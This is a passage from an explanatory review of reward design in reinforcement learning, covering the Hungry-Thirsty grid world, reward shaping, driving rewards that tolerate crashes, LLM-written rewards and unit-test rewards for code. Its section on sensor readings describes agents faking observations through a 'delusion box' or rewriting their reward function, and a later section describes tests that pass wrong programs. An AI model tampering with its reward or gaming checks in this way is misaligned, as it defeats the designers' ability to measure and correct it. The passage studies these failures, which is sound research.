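| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
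| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

Unlike the score, the best reward is negative when the agent is hungry. Singh and colleagues presume that this helps by making the agent explore. The agent's estimates start near zero, so an action that has led to a reward of −0.05 soon looks worse than one it hasn't tried. A reward that is positive when the agent is fed and zero otherwise doesn't encourage exploration in this way, and even the best reward of that kind did very poorly.

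The other difference is the penalty for thirst. While the agent is hungry, each step costs it 0.04 more if it is also thirsty, so drinking pays off immediately instead of only after the walk back to the food. Every reward that beat the best thirst-blind reward had a penalty of this kind. The size mattered a great deal. Some rewards made it so attractive not to be thirsty that the agent drank often and ate too little. (The gap between 1.0 and 0.5 in the last two rows probably matters less, because the agent is so rarely fed.)

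In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a box and eat on the very next step, or the food escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did until then could raise its score. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still penalized a hungry agent less for a half-open box (−0.01) than for a closed one (−0.05). The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty, and it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning about boxes when the food appeared.

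### The optimal reward problem

In a follow-up paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, state the designer's problem in symbols. Let $A$ be an agent that still lacks a reward, $\mathcal{R}_A$ the set of rewards it could use, and $P$ a probability distribution over environments. Running the agent with reward $r$ in environment $E$ produces a history $h$, which covers its whole life, including the time it spends learning. The task score of that history is $F(h)$. The optimal reward is then

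$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\left[F(h)\right]$$

In the grid world, $A$ is the Q-learner, $\mathcal{R}_A$ contains the 3,240 lists, $P$ places the food and water in random corners, and $F$ counts the steps without hunger.

If $\mathcal{R}_A$ includes the score itself, the optimal reward can never do worse than the score, since the designer could always have picked the score. It can do better because the agent has only one life in which to learn. The definition also involves two searches, with the agent's learning nested inside the designer's search. The designer finds what is true in every life, such as that drinking helps the agent to eat, while the agent learns the details of its current life, such as which corner has the water.

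This standard differs from Abel and Bowling's, under which a reward succeeded if it ranked behaviour as the designer did. Here, a reward can rank every policy correctly and still be a poor choice if the agent learns too slowly from it. The optimal reward for one agent also may not be optimal for another, since the formula includes the agent $A$.

The formula also assumes that the designer has a score she trusts. If $F$ omits something she cares about, the search will find the reward that best produces the wrong behaviour. The search takes a lot of computation, and Singh and colleagues could try every candidate only because their world was tiny.

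### An environment inside the agent

Reinforcement learning diagrams usually show the agent in one box and the environment in another, with the reward coming from the environment. Singh and colleagues consider this misleading for animals, because food comes from outside but the animal's own brain produces the reward signal that makes it seek more. Their 2010 paper therefore divides the environment in two. The external environment contains the food and water. The internal environment contains the parts of the animal that the learning system has to deal with but doesn't control directly, including the part that computes the reward. The agent is only the component that learns and decides.

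Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who works on language processing, likewise argued in a 2026 note that the reward belongs to the agent. The field, however, tends to concentrate on models of environments and neglect models of agents, a criticism Abel and colleagues make in *Three Dogmas*.

Some of this is only notation. The Q-learning update takes a number $r$ and works the same way whether the programmer puts the code for $r$ under "agent" or "environment". Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their redrawing does not materially change the framework.

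If the reward is part of the problem, changing it creates a different problem. The designer can instead treat it as part of the agent and tune it as she would a learning rate, as long as she judges the result by a fixed score. The reward can then also use records that the agent keeps, such as how long ago it last visited a square, and agents with different rewards can share one environment.

A reward from the internal environment need not be an agent-internal signal, because an outside observer could check hunger and thirst, just as they could check the robot's battery. Singh and colleagues conclude that we can't distinguish curiosity from hunger in animals by whether the reward comes from inside or outside, because all of an animal's reward signals are internal. They think the two differ only in how directly the rewarded activity contributes to evolutionary success, which is a matter of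 degree.

### When a separate reward helps

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that giving the agent a reward different from the designer's score helps because the agent is limited. An agent with unlimited computing power and memory would do as well as possible with the designer's score as its reward, so no other reward could improve its performance.

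They tested this with a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid made of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's score is the number of worms eaten. The bird learns a model of how its actions change its situation and uses the model to plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

From the worst position, the bird has to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it looks only three steps ahead and the worm is further away than that, every plan promises a reward of zero, so it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues therefore gave it an internal reward with two parts:

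$$R_I(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a,h)}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E(s)$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c(s,a,h)$ is the number of steps since it last took action $a$ in state $s$. The second part is a bonus for taking an action the bird hasn't taken recently in that state. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns $0.9\beta_c$. With this bonus, the bird moves through the corridors systematically.

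For each planning depth, the researchers searched for the best weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$. A bird that doesn't plan acts randomly under any reward, so the internal reward couldn't help it. A bird that plans eight steps ahead is already optimal with the designer's score. At the depths in between, the internal reward helped a lot, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

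The second experiment limited what the bird could see. It could now detect the worm only when standing on the same square, and it kept no memory of which corridors it had just checked. The results over 200,000 steps were:

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded with the designer's score | Less than 0.01 |
| Moving at random | 6 |
| With the best internal reward | 75 |
| Able to remember which corridors it had checked | 115 |

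The bird that used the designer's score as its reward ate fewer than two worms on average in the whole run. Singh and colleagues explain in their 2010 paper that the bird gets stuck because its model predicts food in places where it found food before. The bonus for neglected actions leads it to leave those places. In the best internal reward, this bonus had almost seven times the weight of eating.

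The experiments show that an internal reward can help a limited agent. They are weaker evidence that a designer will find such a reward, since Sorg and colleagues chose the recency bonus expecting systematic exploration to help in these corridors.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

A designer who adds rewards to help her agent may change which behaviour is best. Knox's problem with rewarding steps towards a goal recurs in the corridor with cells A, B and C if she adds 1 for every such step. Walking straight to the goal gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.52. Walking back and forth between A and B forever gives 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.26, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

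Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions avoid this. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains when it moves to a state of higher potential, and it pays when it moves back. Over a whole run, the additions come to

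$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \left(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right) + \left(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\right) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket. If the potentials are bounded, the discounted term at the far end shrinks to zero and only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The new return is the old return minus the potential of the starting state. The agent can't choose where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. If the task has an end, the final state needs a potential of zero, or the last term depends on when the agent finishes.

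In the corridor, let the potentials of A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and let the goal's be 0:

| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B to C | 0 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C to the goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | −2 |
| B back to A | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −1.1 |

The direct walk from A now returns 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.19, which is the original 0.81 minus 1. An agent that steps from B back to A once before continuing originally earned 0.656 and now earns −0.344, also exactly 1 less. Walking straight to the goal is still the best policy, even though reaching it now carries a penalty of 2.

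The most informative potential is the true value of each state, which is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the three cells. Every step forward then earns exactly 0, and standing still in A earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, so the agent gets feedback on a wasted step immediately. A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice she uses a guess, such as the distance to the goal.

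Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of addition may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows something more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) shows that shaping by potentials preserves the whole ranking of behaviours, not only which one is best, if they start from the same distribution of states.

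The additions covered by the guarantee help an agent only temporarily, which is a drawback for limited agents. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with these additions makes the same updates as one without them that starts with the potentials built into its estimates. Singh and colleagues point out in their 2010 paper that an agent eventually unlearns its starting estimates, so the help fades. That is fine for an agent on its way to the optimal policy, but the bird with no memory will never get there and needs a bonus that lasts. Its recency bonus is not a difference of potentials, and neither is the thirst penalty in the grid world, which lowers the agent's reward on every thirsty step and is never offset later. The theorem therefore doesn't cover either of them, and a designer who uses one has to check the results against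 her score.

### How experts write rewards for this world

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) used the Hungry-Thirsty domain to study how people choose rewards in practice. In a survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Booth and colleagues suspected that trial and error produces rewards that work only with the algorithm the expert was using. They call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that fits its training data too closely.

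They first tested this by computer, with episodes of 200 steps. They trained Q-learners on 5,196 reward functions, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and ranked the reward functions by task score each time. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Rankings under different learning rates had a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, and only one pair of algorithms produced rankings with a notable correlation, 0.25.

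With one of the 107 rewards, an agent trained using the DDQN algorithm was fed for about 232,000 of a million training steps, but one trained using A2C was fed for only 107 steps. The difference was smaller in 30 new runs, as expected for a case chosen because it was extreme, but it was still statistically significant.

These experiments also qualify the 2009 result. For Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward Booth and colleagues found was −0.05 when hungry and 0.5 when not, regardless of thirst. The values they allowed did not permit a thirst penalty as small as 0.04, which may partly explain why the best reward ignored thirst. For A2C and a fourth algorithm, PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the task score itself. Whether rewarding drinking helps therefore depends on the learner, as the $A$ in the optimal reward formula implies.

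They then gave the problem to 30 people from four American research universities, most of them PhD students, all with experience or advanced coursework in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and to train agents as often as they liked while thinking aloud. Participants received 40 dollars, plus a 10 dollar bonus if their agents finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled with the original grid, so the other 18 worked with a smaller, four-by-four grid.

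Booth and colleagues tested whether each reward specified the task correctly by computing its best policy and comparing that policy's score with the score of the best policy for the task itself. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were close together in adjacent corners, but only 14 passed when the two were as far apart as possible. Sixteen experts (53%) had therefore misspecified the task in at least one layout.

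One of the failed rewards gave 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of the two, and −0.05 when it was both. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.5 per step. In the small grid, the food can be nine steps away, and the chance of reaching it before thirst returns is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Under this reward, the agent does better by staying at the water than by setting out for food. The participant had said during the session that it was a mistake to give a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty.

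Most participants (83%) had ranked the four bodily states from best to worst and given each a number to match. But rewards accumulate, so a mildly good state that is easy to stay in can yield more total reward than a very good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, Booth and colleagues classed 15 (68%) as having overfitted. They counted a reward as overfitted if another reward the same person had tried did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. They ignored the algorithm the person had chosen, so the count could include people who hadn't overfitted but had picked the worse reward. The finding that 53% misstated the task doesn't have this weakness, because it involves no learning algorithm.

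All but one of the participants added rewards for something other than being fed, although every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone. Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help the algorithm learn. Singh and colleagues had proposed the same separation, but Booth and colleagues add that the second reward may have to change whenever the algorithm does.

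Two later studies tried to help designers by giving them a score for the reward itself. Muslimani and colleagues proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in their 2025 paper. An expert looks at pairs of runs and says which run is better. The designer's reward also ranks each pair, by their returns. If $P$ is the number of pairs on which the two agree and $Q$ the number on which they disagree, the coefficient is

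$$\frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

when there are no ties, with a correction in the denominator when there are. A reward that agrees with the expert on eight pairs out of ten scores 0.6. Because the coefficient uses whole returns, it can expose rewards that look right state by state and add up wrongly. It also requires no training runs. In a study with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between ready-made rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty domain, access to the coefficient raised the rate of successful choices by 41%, and 82% of the participants preferred to have it.

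In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave eleven practitioners a harder task, setting the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All eleven could see the returns of the example runs, and six also saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average. The researchers then trained reward models directly on the expert's preferences.

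### Rewards computed from the agent's own observations

The agent's reward in the grid world is computed from a reading of its own hunger and thirst. Suppose one square had a switch that fixed the reading at "not hungry". Under the best reward found in 2009, an agent that pressed the switch would receive at least 0.5 at every step without eating again, but its task score would stop rising. The designer's search would have rejected this reward if her simulated environments had included the switch, but it can't rule out rewards that fail because of switches she didn't think to include.

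Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a general version of this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). Their delusion box is a device in the environment that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. They considered idealised agents with different aims and concluded that an agent would use the box if it sought reward, tried to reach a goal that it recognised by its observations, or tried to predict its observations correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge of the world would not use it, because it would learn nothing new from the box.

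Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), propose that an agent should judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Let $R_t$ be the present function and $R_{t+k}$ the function that will be in place $k$ steps later, after any tampering. The agent should choose the plan with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_k \gamma^k R_t(s_{t+k}) \quad\text{instead of}\quad \sum_k \gamma^k R_{t+k}(s_{t+k})$$

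If the agent in the grid world could rewrite its four numbers so that every state earned 1, doing so would score very well under the second sum but badly under the first. An agent that then sat still would be hungry and thirsty, and its present reward function gives that state −0.05 per step.

This removes the incentive to rewrite the function, but the delusion box changes the function's input instead. If the current function takes "not hungry" directly from a sensor, a plan to fake the reading still scores well. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem and suggest computing the reward from the agent's model of the actual situation, so that a faked reading earns no reward if the model identifies it as fake. Both remedies need an agent that makes plans and evaluates them. The Q-learner in the grid world does neither, so it could learn from one accidental press of the switch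 to press it again.

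## Driving: hand-written rewards for an outcome with many parts

In the grid world, the designer could check any reward against a simple score, the number of steps without hunger. Driving has no such agreed score. A good trip gets the passenger to the destination quickly, comfortably, legally and without a collision. Any trip also uses fuel, wears out the car and affects people outside it. The designer of a driving reward has to measure all of this and combine the measurements into one number.

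In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had designed reward functions for driving. They reviewed 19 papers, including every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for closer study and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers. The review covers academic research from 2017 to 2020, not the software in commercial cars.

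### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. They count failing any of the first five as a fault and failing any of the last three as a warning sign.

| Check | What goes wrong | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 include shaping |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 |
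| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving even at crash rates people wouldn't accept | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained cars behave badly because the reward encourages it | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward after watching what an agent learns from it | 8 of 8 |
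| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or step length | 9 of 10 |

The totals vary because collisions were impossible in one of the ten closely studied tasks, and only eight research groups described how they designed their rewards.

Two of the counts depend heavily on judgement, because papers rarely identify which terms are shaping, and calling something "missing" requires a list of what a driving reward should contain. Still, of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping, none separated it from the true reward or offered a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. Such terms can do harm. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

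The preference check is mostly arithmetic and compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. People would presumably prefer the parked car. Knox's lecture slides give a toy reward of +1 for each step of progress and −1 for a crash. Four steps and a crash earn 3, and staying parked earns 0.

The published rewards make the same mistake on a larger scale. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' 2017 reward for the driving simulator CARLA adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 2 if the car has moved entirely into the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. A car that drives half of a one-kilometre route and then crashes at 60 km/h therefore earns

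$$500 + 3 - 2 - 0.00002 \approx 501,$$

while a parked car earns 0. Wrecking the car costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A complete trip earns 1,003, so the reward does rank arriving above crashing. It fails only when the alternative to a crash is not driving.

### How much risk a reward accepts

Two of the nine rewards ranked the parked car above the crash. To test them further, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before its expected return fell to that of a parked car.

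Suppose a car crashes on a fraction $p$ of its trips and completes the rest. Its expected return is $(1-p)\,G_{\text{success}} + p\,G_{\text{crash}}$. Setting this equal to the return for staying parked, $G_{\text{idle}}$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{idle}}}{G_{\text{success}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

The paper uses $p$ for the probability of success at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, so the corresponding probability of a crash is $1 - p$. With returns of 10 for success, 0 for staying parked and −10 for a crash, $p$ is 10/20, or one half. A car that crashes on 49% of its trips has an expected return of 0.2, which is still higher than the return for staying parked.

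A harsher penalty lowers the threshold, but with a crash return of −50, another of Knox's examples, it is still one crash in six trips. Lowering it to one in a million would take a crash return of about −10 million. Even that fails if the training program clips rewards to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, because the penalty then counts as only −1.

One of the two remaining rewards, by Isele and colleagues (2018), is for crossing an intersection. It subtracts 0.01 at every step and 10 for a collision, and it adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes about 20 steps and returns 0.8. A parked car loses 0.01 at each of the 100 steps before time runs out, so it returns −1. A crash halfway returns −10.1. The threshold is therefore

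$$p = \frac{0.8 - (-1)}{0.8 - (-10.1)} = \frac{1.8}{10.9} \approx 0.165,$$

or about one crossing in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. For every crash, the car completes $(1-p)/p$ trips and drives half of another, so on a route of length $L$ the distance per collision is

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{p} + 0.5\right) L$$

The crossing is about 20 metres long, which gives one collision every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards, by Cai and colleagues (2019), is for driving through crowds and has a collision penalty that grows with speed. Its threshold is about one trip in 26, or a collision every 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints a crash return of −516 for this reward, but the threshold matches −2,342, which is what the reward formula gives.)

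The paper takes its crash rates for human drivers from police-reported collisions in the United States. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds crash most often per kilometre. Knox and colleagues multiplied this age group's rate by 37 to roughly estimate how often they would crash when drunk. Cai's reward would rank driving above staying parked even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers.

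The comparison is rough because police reports miss many minor collisions, and both routes are short stretches of difficult road, which probably have more crashes per kilometre than a motorway. These differences seem unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000. The calculation is more sensitive to the parked car's return. Cai's reward contains only penalties, and the parked car loses 120 points because Knox and colleagues let it wait the full two minutes. If refusing a trip scored 0, the reward would rank staying parked above even a perfect trip, which returns −31.

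Large crash penalties also pose a practical problem, because an agent still learning to drive crashes often and may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value during training. They leave testing these remedies to future work.

### Why the faults arise

Distance in metres, speed in km/h and collision damage have no natural common scale, so designers have to choose how much each counts. All eight groups that described their process had adjusted their reward terms or weights until the trained car drove acceptably. As with the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study, this trial and error tests a reward only with the algorithms and situations the designers tried.

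Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. Government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death; the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. Even with a common currency, designers still have to choose what to measure. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but most passengers would prefer the second.

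Shaping terms can also outweigh the outcome. Wang and colleagues' 2020 reward gives 100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision, and a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles, which comes to 7.5 per second on an empty road. Knox and colleagues calculate that a successful one-kilometre trip takes a minute and returns about 550. The distance bonus makes up 450 of that, and seven seconds of it more than offsets the collision penalty. A designer who cares about both fuel costs and safety may want some trade-off between them, but she has no such reason to give up safety for a shaping bonus.

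The discount factor can worsen the problem by giving late consequences too little weight. The return calculations above omit it because Knox and colleagues consider undiscounted returns the right measure for trips that end. But nearly all the papers used discounting during training, and its effect depends on the length of a step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, an event a minute away has a weight of $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.002. With steps of two seconds, the weight is 0.74. Liang and colleagues (2018) used a factor of 0.9 with steps of 0.1 seconds. At those settings, a collision penalty of 100 counts for about 0.5 when the collision is five seconds away, while driving at 60 km/h earns 60 at every step.

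### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers test their rewards only in situations they think of. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environment she wrote it for. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward includes no penalty for it.

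The method describes a reward as a list of weights $w$ on features of a route, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses. The designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, while her true weights are $w^*$. The central assumption is that she is more likely to write $\tilde w$ if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

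Here $\tilde\phi$ contains the average feature counts of an agent that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\, P(w^*)$$

The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer might have written. If the training environment has no lava, the lava count is zero whatever she writes, so her reward provides no information about the lava weight. The robot then samples several plausible sets of weights and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves 3 points and the plausible lava weights go down to −10. In the worst case, the shortcut scores 7 points less than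 the long way, so the robot takes the long way.

In simulated grids, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw numbers for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as a familiar terrain, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The researchers generated the faulty rewards themselves, so these experiments don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the formula assumes.

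For driving, the method could help with missing attributes when the missing outcome never came up in training. It might also correct risk tolerance in some cases. If a trained car never crashes in the simulator, a true crash penalty of 10,000 explains the designer's choice at least as well as the 10 she wrote, and a cautious planner would allow for the higher penalty. But if the car crashes often in training and the designer keeps the reward anyway, the method treats this as evidence that she doesn't mind crashes very much, so it can't repair a reward that already produces bad driving in the environment she tested.

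Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot planning for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and they suggest that it should ask the designer instead. Their method also requires the true reward to be close to a weighted sum of the available features. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), relaxes this requirement by allowing any family of true rewards for which approximate Bayesian inference is feasible. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment instead of finding a single set of weights that works in all of them, and the program infers one true reward from these separate rewards.

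### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a robot task and the simulator's source code without its reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward programs. Eureka trained an agent on each program that ran, then selected the program whose agent had the best task score. GPT-4 received that program, along with a record of how each reward term and the task score had changed during training, and wrote 16 revisions. Eureka ran five separate searches of five rounds each, producing up to 400 reward programs per task.

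Ma and colleagues report that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. That figure appears to include ties, because their breakdown lists 24 tasks (also 83%) on which Eureka matched or beat the experts. The training settings favoured the human rewards because other researchers had tuned the settings for those rewards. But Eureka could check its candidate rewards against the same task score used in the final comparison.

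People supplied that score. Eureka therefore automates Singh and colleagues' search for the best reward, and it keeps the task score separate from the training reward, as Knox and colleagues recommend. This could limit the damage from shaping, because the search is unlikely to select a reward with a shaping term that lowers the score. It could also replace much of the manual trial and error, although the selected reward may still suit only the algorithm used in the search. But if the score ranks crashing above staying parked, the selected rewards may do the same.

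Several later systems write rewards for driving, and they differ mainly in where the score comes from. *LearningFlow* (2025) gives its language models success rates and data on each reward term. A success rate alone is a poor guide to safety, since a crashed car and a parked car both count as failures. With a return of 1 for arriving and 0 for crashing or staying parked, the formula for $p$ gives a threshold of 1, so any car that sometimes arrives scores higher than one that stays parked.

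Other systems use human judgements. *DriveMind* (2025) describes an earlier one, Revolve, which selects reward code using driving examples annotated by people. *DriveMind* warns that the code may be invalid or overfitted, and that a version that labels its own examples may reinforce unintended biases. *AED* (2025) extends a method that learns from human preferences to traffic with several vehicles, where the reward must also account for who is responsible for a collision. Preferences could correct how a reward ranks crashes and parked cars, but would not by themselves correct its risk tolerance, because the ranking is the same whether a crash has a return of −10 or −10 million.

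*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tries to train superhuman racing agents with no task score and only limited human feedback. In *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (2025), the language model rates each driving decision from 0 to 10 instead of writing code, and the system adds the rating to the ordinary reward. The rating is another shaping term without the guarantee that potential-based shaping has. If every rating is positive, a car also collects more reward by staying on the road longer. One version of the system avoids this by subtracting a neutral midpoint, so poor decisions lower the reward.

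Much of the work from 2026 tries to improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate rewards as a tree and reports good results on complex control tasks, but it still has to train agents repeatedly. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Eureka's search because its redundant rounds add to the evaluation required. A faster search would still need a score that treats crashes correctly.

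Knox and colleagues note that nearly all their checks work regardless of how the reward was produced. When a language model writes reward programs, a designer could therefore compute the returns each program gives a parked car, a crash and a completed trip, and discard any program that fails the check before training an agent.

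## Code that must pass tests: pass-or-fail rewards for language models

A reward for driving is hard to write because the designer has to weigh comfort, speed and safety against each other. A reward for programming looks easier, because a computer can run a finished program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Each of these checks, called a unit test, either passes or fails, so the designer can give a reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

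A reward from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for training language models this way. Developers had commonly used a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces it with a checking function $v(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the model's answer, and trains the policy to maximise

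$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[v(x, y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

The second term is the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists several kinds of check, including unit tests, programs that compare the final answer to a maths problem with a known answer, proof checkers, and language models that act as judges. A few recent methods instead use an agent-internal signal, the model's own confidence in the known answer. Many systems give a reward of only 0 or 1 to make the check harder to exploit, according to Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

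Tests can still be wrong in two ways. Suppose a task asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [1, 2, 3], [4] and [0, 7]. A program that returns the last number passes all three. This is a false positive: the tests accept wrong work. Now suppose the tests call the function `largest`, a name the task never mentioned. A correct program that calls it `find_max` fails, which is a false negative. If $r^*$ is 1 for correct work and 0 otherwise, and $\tilde r$ is the result of the check, the two error rates are

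$$\rho^+ = P(\tilde r = 1 \mid r^* = 0), \qquad \rho^- = P(\tilde r = 0 \mid r^* = 1)$$

The two errors affect training differently. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes four programs for a task. One is correct, one is wrong but passes, and two fail. Both passing programs get the same advantage, so training reinforces the wrong one as strongly as the correct one. If the tests reject everything the model writes, all four scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. If they reject only programs that lack some unstated detail, the model learns to supply that detail.

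### Tests that reject correct programs

Some of the most careful evidence on wrong rejections comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks for measuring finished models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and writes a change to the code, called a patch, which must pass hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix. OpenAI released this version of SWE-bench in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each problem.

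OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three bugs.

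The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model often failed. The audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and some of the unaudited problems may have faults too.

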